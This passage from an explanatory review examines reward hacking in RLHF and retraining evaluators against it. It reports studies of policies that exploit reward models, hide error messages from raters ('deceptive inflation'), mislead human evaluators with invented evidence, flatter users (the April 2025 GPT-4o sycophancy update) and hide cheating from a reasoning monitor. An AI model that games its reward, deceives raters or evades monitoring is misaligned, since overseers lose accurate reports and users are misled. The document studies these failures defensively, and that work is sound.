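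That set contains no evidence against length, so a third reward model trained only on it may well repeat the first one's mistake if both start from the same base network. The third policy, which also restarts from the original model, can then learn to give long answers again. Pooling keeps the earlier comparisons in the data, so the reward model still trains on evidence against length after the policy stops producing it.

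The reactors in Enquist and colleagues' simulations had the same problem with appearances no actor was using. Pooling data across rounds also has a drawback, because the newest exploit makes up a smaller share of the data each time. By the fourth round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, only a quarter of the pooled comparisons came from the latest policy.

Sampling old data helped only slightly, which suggests that returning exploits were not a major problem over four rounds. However, about 250 comparisons from each round may have been too few to stop exploits from returning, and a gold score does not show which exploits a policy uses. Recording exploits by name gives more direct evidence.

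### Penalties written during training

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, tested such a method, called Dynalize. It keeps the reward model frozen but changes the total reward as training proceeds. Every five steps, a large language model examines 32 recent outputs and their scores. It can then add one penalty to a list by describing a bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A smaller model checks every output against the list, and the policy receives

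reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalized habits in the output.

A penalty comes off the list when none of the outputs sampled at a step shows the habit.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on counseling and story writing. The counseling reward model had learned from the preferences of clinical psychologists, and the story reward model from readers' preferences. They measured quality separately with two benchmarks that use a language model as judge. MindEval rates simulated counseling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench Creative Writing rates stories from 0 to 100.

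| Benchmark | Training reward | Best result | Result at step 200 | Reward model's score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MindEval | Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| MindEval | With penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 0.92 |
| EQ-Bench | Reward model only | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
| EQ-Bench | With penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 | 10.93 |

The policies trained on the reward model alone ended with higher reward-model scores and lower quality. The model that wrote the penalties also judged the benchmarks, which could have favored the method. But the method's leads were at least as large when two other language models judged the same counseling conversations.

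The exploits were mostly stylistic. Without penalties, about 60% of counseling replies eventually began with "Okay," and almost every story contained the word "galactic," regardless of the prompt. On MindEval, the rating for natural and varied communication fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while the rating for clinical accuracy and competence fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

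A reward model that scores one reply at a time can't detect that most replies begin with "Okay", which is harmless in any single reply. Baldo and colleagues therefore also trained on conversations of up to four replies, so that the reward model's input included the policy's earlier replies. Quality still fell when they used the reward model alone.

Of the 35 penalties in the two main runs, only the one for excessive length was dropped and later restored. In the story-writing run, it was added at step 25 and again at step 45, because the exploit had come back. Dropping a penalty can therefore let an exploit return, but most exploits in these runs did not come back within 200 steps.

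### Retraining on known exploits

Baldo and colleagues then asked whether they could use the recorded habits to repair the reward model. They took outputs from the counseling run and built about 15,000 new comparisons. In each, the preferred reply had triggered no penalties and had scored in the top quarter under the original reward model. The rejected reply answered the same prompt but had triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to about 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model.

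The retrained reward model's accuracy on the test set was 78.61%, compared with 78.48% for the original. When a policy trained against it, MindEval scores again rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept climbing. Adding penalties during training again gave better results than using the reward model alone.

Baldo and colleagues' penalty lists only partly support their description of the exploits in this run as mostly different from the earlier ones. Of the 15 new penalties, four concern asking several questions at once or restating the client's words before a question, and the original list already covered both habits. One penalty has the same name in both lists. Retraining therefore failed to remove some of the exploits it had targeted.

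Some of the other exploits were new, such as closing a conversation with a fragment like "Night." Many of the original penalties were for wordy replies, so the new reward model may have learned to favor short ones too strongly. The cowbird eggs in an earlier section could similarly shrink until they were smaller than the hosts' own.

This experiment tested retraining more narrowly than Wolf and colleagues' study, with only one round and no new human judgments of the outputs. Because the original reward model helped select the preferred replies, the new pairs could also pass on any of its errors that the penalties had missed. The result is good evidence against patching a reward model with a list of known faults, but weaker evidence against repeated retraining on new human judgments.

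### Updating the evaluator alongside the policy

Developers can reduce lag by updating the evaluator during a training run rather than after it. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) gives a reason to do this even if the policy does not exploit the evaluator's flaws. As a policy improves, its answers to a given prompt become closer in quality. Evaluators judge small differences less reliably, so an evaluator trained on earlier answers gives a weaker signal.

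Hong, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *COOPER*, updated a reward model at every step while it trained a policy to solve mathematics problems. The reward model saw a reference answer alongside the policy's solution and estimated whether the solution was correct. Each update used a pair of solutions:

1. A rule-based program found a solution by the current policy that matched the reference answer.
2. Another language model rewrote that solution so that it reached a wrong answer.
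3. The program confirmed that the rewritten answer was wrong.
4. The reward model learned to score the first solution above the second.

The program suited this role because it seldom accepted wrong answers. In a preliminary test, 96% of the solutions it accepted were correct. However, it recognized only 63% of all correct solutions, often because it couldn't parse the others.

Hong and colleagues compared this method with a frozen reward model and with using the program's verdict directly as the reward. The figures are average accuracies, in percent, on five sets of mathematics problems.

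| Policy | Before training | Frozen reward model | Program alone | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54.93 | 38.91 | 57.48 | 58.02 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 38.50 | 24.80 | 42.19 | 42.69 |

Accuracy on one of the problem sets collapsed around step 120 with the frozen reward model, as the reward rose to nearly its maximum of 1. When the reward model was updated, the reward stayed near 0.5 and accuracy kept improving.

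This is the clearest case in which updating an evaluator prevented a collapse. But the program alone did almost as well, so the success depended on a trustworthy outside check. The wrong answers in the pairs also came from another model, so the updates did not train the reward model on the ones the policy was exploiting. The updates may have worked because the reward model kept changing, so no single exploit earned a high reward for long.

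Results from robotics are similar. The survey *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which a reward model estimated a robot arm's chance of completing a task. They refitted the model to the robot's own attempts between rounds of training. After two rounds, success had risen from 64% to 84% on one task and from 60% to 86% on another. These final rates were 8 to 12 percentage points higher than with the same reward model frozen.

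The timing of updates can also matter. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) alternates between training a policy and training a rubric, the criteria used to score the policy's answers, and uses the rewards to determine when to switch. Replacing this rule with a fixed schedule lowered the policy's average benchmark score from 73.0 to 71.3 and the evaluator's score on RewardBench 2, a test of how well evaluators identify better answers, from 49.2 to 44.3. This fits the earlier finding that the outcome of retraining depends on how much each side changes before the other responds.

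Some evaluators do not need updating. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge model rewarded answers according to its estimate of the probability that they were correct. The judge was calibrated without seeing the policy's answers, but it remained accurate as they changed. Across the 25,600 answers in each run, its average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. An ordinary judge's probabilities were about half as accurate, but it also gave correct answers too little credit rather than overrating wrong ones. The task or the length of training may therefore have given the policy little opportunity to exploit either judge.

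### Searching for exploits in advance

Ordinary retraining corrects errors only after a policy has exposed them. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, instead trained a separate policy to search for errors before the main policy was trained. It used two reward models. The adversarial policy looked for answers that the target model scored above average but the other model scored very low, by maximizing

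target model's score − λ × other model's score,

where λ was greater than 1. A large disagreement of this kind usually meant that the answer was bad and that the target model had overrated it.

The adversarial policy found errors in well-regarded reward models without being told what to look for. One model gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the reward model had scored the worse answer higher in 100%, 83% and 79% of the pairs they examined for the three models.

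To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to its training data, each marking an ordinary answer as better than an adversarial one. They then retrained the model from scratch and repeated the search for adversarial answers. After two rounds the search no longer succeeded, and further rounds brought little benefit. Adding many more than 1,000 examples made the results worse, perhaps because the examples were too alike.

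Policies trained on the repaired reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as with ordinary RLHF, but in the simulated setting their best gold score was only slightly higher. The method mainly delayed or reduced overoptimization, and it took about three times as much computation. It can't find errors that both reward models share, so exploits may remain even when the search finds none.

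The repair raised the reward model's accuracy by less than one percentage point on RewardBench, an earlier version of the evaluator test mentioned above. The other experiments show a similar pattern.

| Experiment | Evaluator's test accuracy before | Evaluator's test accuracy after | Effect on the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldo and colleagues | 78.48% | 78.61% | Quality still fell |
| Bukharin and colleagues | 83.29% | 83.99% | Improvement lasted two to three times as long |
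| Hong and colleagues | 89.42% | About 89.7% | Accuracy rose instead of collapsing |

The evaluator's test accuracy hardly changed in any of these experiments, but the effects of retraining on policy training ranged from almost none to preventing a collapse. A fixed test consists mostly of ordinary answers, while a policy can exploit the evaluator with only a few kinds of answer that score too highly. To find out whether retraining has worked, developers therefore have to train a policy against the retrained evaluator and check the results, rather than rely on test accuracy.

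Small tests can also mislead in the other direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that developers adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with human labels on 80% of a small set of cases. With the same instructions, it agreed on only 51.9% of the full set.

### When the evaluator learns from itself

In the successful experiments above, an outside source, such as a gold model, a reference answer or a robot's actual success, helped correct the evaluator. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, April 2026) warns that without such a source, an evaluator and a policy that adapt only to each other may settle on shortcuts that both treat as success.

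The confident-answer example shows how this could happen. Suppose that the policy bluffs on every wrong answer, so 60% of its confident answers are correct, but the evaluator estimates that all of them are. In each round, a share g of the evaluator's new labels comes from outside checks, and the evaluator supplies the rest itself. If its current estimate is s, its next estimate is

0.6g + (1 − g)s.

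With g = 0, the estimate stays at 100%, the evaluator's labels agree perfectly with its predictions, and the policy receives the highest possible score. Any other estimate would be just as stable, so the process does not favor the correct one. With g = 0.1, the error shrinks by a tenth each round, and the estimate is about 74% after ten rounds. A small amount of outside information can therefore eventually correct the evaluator, if that information is accurate and covers the answers the policy is exploiting.

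Wang and colleagues cite one experiment as evidence for their warning. In *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a single language model wrote answers and ranked them to produce its own reward. It trained on a mixture of these self-scored tasks, checkable reasoning problems and outside preference data. Without the preference data, the model scored 62.39 on RewardBench, compared with about 85 for mixtures that included that data.

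This result shows that the model did not become a good evaluator without outside preferences. Its judgment still improved slightly from the untrained model's score of 57.22, so the result doesn't show a collapse. With outside preferences, self-scoring did no obvious harm. A mixture of preference data and self-scored tasks, with no reasoning problems, still scored 84.70. The full mixture also produced a better policy than a separate frozen reward model did, scoring 44.84 against 42.24 on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

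Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, came closer to showing joint drift. They added one small set of parameters to a model and trained that set to write programs, compare pairs of programs and repair faulty ones. They trained a second model only to write programs. After five rounds, the first model's outputs had moved about 34 times as far from the original model's as the second model's had, measured by KL divergence. The first model solved 77.1% of a separate set of problems on the first attempt, compared with 79.6% for both the second model and the original. After one more round, it had its best score yet on its training problems but remained below the original on the separate set.

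The difference after five rounds is about four problems out of 164, and each version had only one run. More importantly, the reward in both versions came from running the programs, never from the model's own judgments. The added training consisted mostly of repairing programs, with little weight on comparing them. The experiment suggests that shared parameters can drift harmfully, but it doesn't test whether an evaluator and a policy will come to accept the same shortcut.

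Wang and colleagues' review also describes work by Baker and colleagues, who used one language model to monitor another's written reasoning for signs of cheating on programming tasks. The monitor detected cheating well at first. Once its verdicts became part of the training reward, models could learn to hide their intentions in the written reasoning while continuing to cheat. The reasoning and the monitor's verdicts then both appeared to show that nothing was wrong, although the monitor had not adapted.

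*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) also studies collapse, but in much smaller networks that train without outside labels. Predictions based on a network's initial state tended to underestimate its risk of collapse, because the effect of learning one problem on the others changed during training. This makes the warning more plausible, but language models may behave differently.

None of these experiments shows a language model and its evaluator converging on a shared shortcut. A direct test would train two otherwise identical pairs of policy and evaluator, one with regular outside judgments and one without. People or programs outside the process would then have to check whether the scores of the pair without outside judgments rose while the quality of its answers fell.

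### What the experiments measured

The experiments used different standards of success, and few of them bear directly on honesty.

| Study | Standard of success | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Gold reward model | Simulated preference |
| Baldo and colleagues | Language-model judges | Quality of counseling and stories |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Gold reward model and language-model judges | Preference |
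| Lu and colleagues | Language-model judge and answer keys | Preference and correct mathematics |
| Hong and colleagues | Reference answers | Correct mathematics |
| *Calibrated Decision Rewards* | Answer key | Correct answers and the accuracy of the judge's probabilities |
| Batjargal and Tomuro | Unit tests | Working programs |

Preference studies can't distinguish an honest answer from a false one that the judge likes equally well. If retraining makes the evaluator more likely to share a judge's mistake, these studies count that as an improvement. Gauthier and colleagues' truthfulness test has the same weakness because a language model judged the answers.

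Checking answers against a key avoids that problem, but it does not measure honesty. Suppose training raises the policy's accuracy in the confident-answer example from 60% to 70%, but the policy still states every answer confidently. A user still cannot tell from the wording which answers are correct. A policy could also learn to hedge all its wrong answers without solving any more problems, and its measured accuracy would not change.

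In the experiments with mathematics and code, researchers already identify wrong answers. To find out whether retraining restores honest signaling, they could also record how often the policy states those answers confidently and compare the rate from one round to the next.

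## Human raters as receivers that may not adapt

In RLHF, a policy's output has two receivers, the human raters who judge it and the reward model that learns to predict their judgments. Retraining updates the reward model using raters' judgments of newer outputs, but nothing in the procedure changes how the raters judge.

The earlier examples of retraining assumed that fresh judgments reveal which confident answers are wrong. Suppose instead that raters recognize only 30% of wrong confident answers and approve all other confident answers. A reward model that matches their judgments perfectly then gives a bluff an average score of 0.7. With a lying cost of 0.3, a bluff earns 0.4 more than a hedge, so the policy bluffs whenever its answer is wrong. In the next round raters see more bluffs but still approve 70% of them, so the refitted reward model gives the same scores.

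Only 68% of the answers these raters approve are correct, which is below the 75% needed to make acceptance worthwhile. A user who relied on their approval would lose 0.06 per question. Raters who adapt would notice this and become more suspicious. If raters don't adapt, even a fully up-to-date reward model can reward the answers that fool them. Experiments that use a gold reward model in place of raters can't detect this failure.

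### Judging by a fixed belief

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who see only part of what a policy did. Several courses of events can look the same to such a rater. The rater scores what they see by averaging the values of these possibilities, weighted by how likely each one seems. These weights are the rater's belief rule, and they stay the same whatever the policy does.

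Ordinary RLHF treats raters' judgments as if the raters had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, it favors the policy with the highest average value as raters see it.

In one of their examples, a policy installs graphics drivers and may then try to install CUDA, a package that needs those drivers. It can stop after the drivers, attempt CUDA with normal logging, or attempt it with error messages suppressed. Raters see only the log. A successful CUDA installation appears in the log whether or not errors are suppressed, but a log that ends after the drivers could mean that the policy stopped there or that it hid a failure.

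Let the outcomes have these values:

- drivers and CUDA both installed: 11
- drivers only, with no attempt at CUDA: 1
- drivers installed and a visible CUDA failure: −4
- drivers installed and a hidden CUDA failure: −5

Suppose an attempt succeeds half the time, and raters who see a short log think there is a 50% chance of a hidden failure. They value the short log at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2. The last column of the table shows what would happen if a short log made them certain of a hidden failure.

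| Policy | True value | Apparent value at 50% suspicion | Apparent value at 100% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1.0 | −2.0 | −5.0 |
| Attempt CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempt CUDA and hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

At 50% suspicion, RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has a higher apparent value than a reference policy, here the truly best one, and raters overestimate it more on average. Raters value each hidden failure at −2 instead of −5, and half of all attempts fail, so they overestimate the error-hiding policy by 1.5 on average.

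A policy benefits from hiding errors whenever a short log looks better to the rater than a visible failure. With these values, that happens when suspicion is below 5/6. In simulations, the trained policy switched from hiding errors to logging them exactly at the predicted threshold.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. Suppose an attempt to install CUDA succeeds only 10% of the time, so the best choice is to stop after installing the drivers, which has a true value of 1. If raters are 90% sure that a short log hides a failure, they value the short log that stopping produces at −4.4. They value attempting CUDA with normal logging at −2.5, so RLHF selects the attempt. This is *overjustification*, in which raters underestimate the selected policy less than the reference policy, but its true value is lower. Here RLHF favors an attempt that will probably fail, because its log shows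 raters that nothing is hidden.

Lang and colleagues prove that if RLHF selects a policy that is worse than the truly best one, and the best one doesn't also maximize apparent value, the selected policy must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what raters see. For any policy,

average overestimate − average underestimate = apparent value − true value.

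The selected policy has a higher apparent value than the best policy but a lower true value. Its apparent value must therefore overestimate its true value by more, or underestimate it by less, than the best policy's does.

### Beliefs that match the policy's behavior

The raters in the first case are wrong about the policy their own judgments produce. Once the policy hides every error, a short log always means a hidden failure, but the raters still put the chance of one at 50%. This is therefore not a signaling equilibrium, which requires the receiver's beliefs to match what the sender does.

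If raters learned this and their suspicion rose to 100%, normal logging would have the highest apparent value, and the policy would stop producing short logs. This is an equilibrium as long as suspicion stays above 83%, and no other behavior by the policy is stable. But once short logs disappear, raters get no more evidence about what they mean. Their suspicion could fade without any immediate consequence, like the unused responses that drifted in Enquist and colleagues' simulations, until a policy tried hiding errors again.

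In an appendix, Lang and colleagues show that a policy's apparent value would equal its true value if raters knew the policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, conditions they describe as unrealistic. Even accurate beliefs would not always lead to the best policy. In the case with a 10% chance of success, if the policy always stopped after the drivers, well-informed raters would value a short log at 1. A hidden attempt would then have an apparent value of 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 1 = 2, so the policy would switch to hidden attempts. Once raters learned of this, they would lower the value of a short log to −5, and the policy would switch to normal logging, which has a true value of −2.5.

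In this example, adaptation therefore removes the deception but not the overjustification. To get the policy to stop after installing the drivers, the raters would have to commit to scoring a visible success below a short log, even though success is the outcome they value most.

### Correcting for what raters believe

Developers could instead account for the raters' beliefs when interpreting the feedback, without trying to change them. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases, giving the reward-learning system the raters' exact belief rule. The system found the best policy in three of them, once by luck. In the fourth, it still chose to hide errors. Raters can't tell from a success message whether error messages were switched off, so their feedback can't show whether they would mind.

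A full list of a rater's beliefs about every possible course of events would be impossible to write down. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by a smaller number of features. The rater's feedback on an observation is then

Σ (how strongly the rater believes each feature is present) × (how much the rater values that feature).

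The motivating example is an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered in front of the ball, but on video it seemed to be holding the ball, and evaluators approved. Suppose a rater scores such a video 9 because they believe with strength 0.9 that the hand is grasping the ball. If the developers know this belief, they can infer that a real grasp is worth 10 and give the hovering hand a reward of 0, despite the rater's 9.

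This method discounts the misleading output on the rater's behalf. It works fully only if the rater's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. For example, if a rater always believes that a grasped ball is also undamaged, the feedback can't show how much each feature matters. Lang and Forré don't expect anyone to specify a rater's beliefs exactly, but they prove that a richer model can replace the exact one if it can represent every pattern of values and feedback that the exact one allows. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a large AI model. The proposal is theoretical, and developers would still have to find out when raters' beliefs changed.

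### Raters misled after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a policy's errors harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known answers. In one, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program to solve a problem.

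For the questions, they trained one policy against a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another against a general reward model based on preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare models. For programming, the reward was whether the program passed the two simplest available tests. This imitated the evaluators, who typically wrote two or three simple tests of their own. The reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts almost as closely (0.59) as those verdicts correlated with each other (0.63).

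Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged outputs from before and after training. They had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program, and earned more for correct judgments. The false approval rate below is the share of wrong outputs they judged correct, counting only problems the policy got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate | False approval rate |
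|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the outputs were hardly more correct. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

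The policies had learned to support wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote. Evaluators used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result. Most evaluators got worse (71%, 76% and 90% in the three cases), so a few gullible people can't explain it either. When Wen and colleagues used true correctness as the reward instead, accuracy improved and wrong outputs misled people far less often.

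The policies learned to exploit a frozen stand-in for these evaluators without training directly on their verdicts, and the same tricks then worked on people. If developers had retrained a reward model on the new verdicts, it would have learned to predict approval for most of the wrong answers to the reading questions.

However, the experiment did not test whether raters can learn. Wen and colleagues did not tell evaluators which policy had produced an output, so evaluators couldn't come to trust one policy less than the other. Evaluators also worked under time limits, and experts with unlimited time might have caught many more of the errors.

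*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern with other measures. RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%. On a benchmark about buying products, it also increased empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements).

### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged them to act impulsively.

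According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT-4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users' ratings can favor agreeable answers, so they probably made the problem worse. In an earlier statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback."

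The checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Its automated evaluations of behavior also looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

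The release finished on Friday, April 25. The company was monitoring early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. So users' feedback helped expose within days a problem that their approval had probably helped cause.

OpenAI's account is weaker evidence about the thumbs-up signal than an experiment would be, because the update combined several changes and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. The account is clearer evidence about testing, where users' approval couldn't serve as an independent check on a model trained partly to win that approval.

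### When people learn to discount

People can learn to discount an AI system's claims if they find out when it was wrong. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people an AI system's answers to a visual task, along with its stated confidence. Over 50 trials, participants judged whether each answer was correct and immediately learned whether they were right. This feedback was their only way to check, because the two quantities the AI claimed to compare were equal.

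One group that saw an overconfident AI at first accepted 62% of its wrong answers. By the last ten trials, the group accepted only 19% of the AI's wrong answers but 92% of its correct ones, so participants had not simply become suspicious of all its answers.

Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model in which a person converts the AI's stated confidence c into a perceived chance v that it is correct:

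log( v / (1 − v) ) = b + w × log( c / (1 − c) ).

Here b is the person's baseline trust, and w is how strongly they respond to differences in confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between v and the outcome. In the overconfident group, average baseline trust fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while w rose from about 0.5 to nearly 3. With these values, a stated confidence of 60% implies about a 70% chance of being correct at the start and about a one-third chance at the end. The AI was almost always wrong when it stated 60% confidence, so participants had still not discounted its confidence enough.

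Another group saw an AI that was more often correct when it stated low confidence. This signal was as informative as the others, but participants had to reverse its meaning. In this group, 44% of participants failed to learn, compared with less than 15% in each of the other groups.

People may find it harder to discount an AI system's advice when the system can argue for its answers. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. Some participants learned the correct answer after each discussion.

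With this feedback, people followed consistently helpful models 67% of the time and consistently unhelpful ones 21% of the time. Without it, they followed the helpful models 38% of the time and the unhelpful ones 48%. Participants without feedback could still have noticed contradictions or weak arguments over several conversations, but they didn't come to trust the unhelpful models less.

Even with feedback, participants did not fully discount the unhelpful model's advice. In the first experiment, with 123 participants, the unhelpful model was wrong in four discussions in a row but still persuaded 61% of its participants in the fifth. Each question had only two possible answers, so someone who expected the model to keep being wrong could have chosen the answer it didn't recommend.

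Jones and colleagues chose a final question that each participant was unsure about. In the fourth discussion, about a question participants had answered confidently, the unhelpful model succeeded only 35% of the time when it disagreed with them. Four errors were apparently enough to make people defend an opinion they already held, but not to make them distrust the model where they had no firm opinion. Raters have the same difficulty distrusting a model when they can't check its answers.

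Participants rated the unhelpful model as wrong much more often than the helpful one, but they couldn't tell whether the unhelpful model was mistaken or deliberately misleading them. That distinction matters less for discounting the model's statements than whether the errors will continue.

In both studies, people adapted to an AI system that followed a fixed pattern. These results may not extend to a policy that trains on people's reactions, because it could change its tactics as they learned.

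### Employers and AI-written applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied applications for coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send employers a short written proposal and a price. Before language models became common, writing a proposal for a specific job took effort, and workers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job successfully. A tailored proposal was therefore a costly signal of the kind Spence described.

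Galdin and Silbert used a language model to score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on how well they fitted the job. The average score rose from 5.2 before language models to 7.5 in a sample from after March 2024. Among hired workers, the score no longer predicted whether they would complete the job.

Employers responded by giving the proposals less weight. Among applications that they probably read, one extra point had improved a worker's chances as much as a price cut of about $9. In the later sample, it was equivalent to a cut of about $3. Employers continued to give the signal some weight, perhaps because they were still adapting or because it indicated something other than whether the job would be completed.

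These employers had reasons to adapt that most raters lack. Bad hires cost them money, and they could see whether the work got done. But Galdin and Silbert didn't observe how the employers learned, and some may simply have heard that applicants were using ChatGPT.

Discounting protects the employer better than the honest worker. When Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without written signals, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and those from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Workers' total gains fell by 4%, but employers were almost unaffected because lower wages made up for less able workers. The confident-answer example with no lying cost has a similar result.

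### What raters need in order to adapt

Above all, raters need to find out which of the answers they accepted were wrong. A small sample can be enough if such errors are common. Suppose that a policy bluffs on every wrong answer, so 40% of its confident answers are false, and that raters learn the truth about a random sample of those they accepted. With ten results, there is about a 17% chance that at least 75% of the sample will be correct, which would make confident answers look worth accepting. With 50 results, the chance is just over 1%. Rarer errors would require a larger sample, or one aimed at the answers where developers suspect them.

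Raters who see results only for the answers they accepted can learn that they were too trusting, but not that they were too suspicious. If they have started to reject every confident answer, they won't learn that the policy has become honest. Developers would have to check some rejected answers too.

Raters also need to know which outputs to trust less. If developers mix outputs from several policies without labels, an error by one policy lowers trust in all of them or in none. Developers could help by telling raters which outputs came from the same policy, or which features the wrong answers shared.

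Outside experiments, people often learn of errors late or never. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask language models about things they don't know, so they have trouble noticing mistakes. The results of financial or career advice may take years to appear and depend on much besides the advice. Some historical and political questions never get a definite answer.

Simulating the consequences of an answer before asking for a rating can avoid the delay. *RLHS* (2025) tested this with AI systems that advised people on purchases. Users were slightly more satisfied at first with a model trained on immediate ratings, but their satisfaction fell sharply once they learned how their purchases had turned out. Models trained on ratings given after simulated outcomes did better on every measure when tested outside their training setting. The simulation has to reveal the relevant errors,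 so the method is less useful when nobody can predict the consequences of a wrong answer.

Developers can also help raters decide, for example by showing them another model's critique of the answer. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most research on critiques, debates and similar aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. The critic is also a sender, and if developers train it on raters' approval, it may learn to write persuasive objections whether or not they are correct.

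Finally, what raters learn affects the reward model only through the comparisons used to train it. Pooling comparisons from every round worked best for Wolf and colleagues, but their simulated rater never changed its standards. Suppose human raters trusted confident answers for three rounds and learned to discount them in the fourth. If each round supplied the same number of comparisons, three quarters of the pool would still train the reward model to favor confident answers. Developers would have to remove the older comparisons or ask the raters to judge them again.
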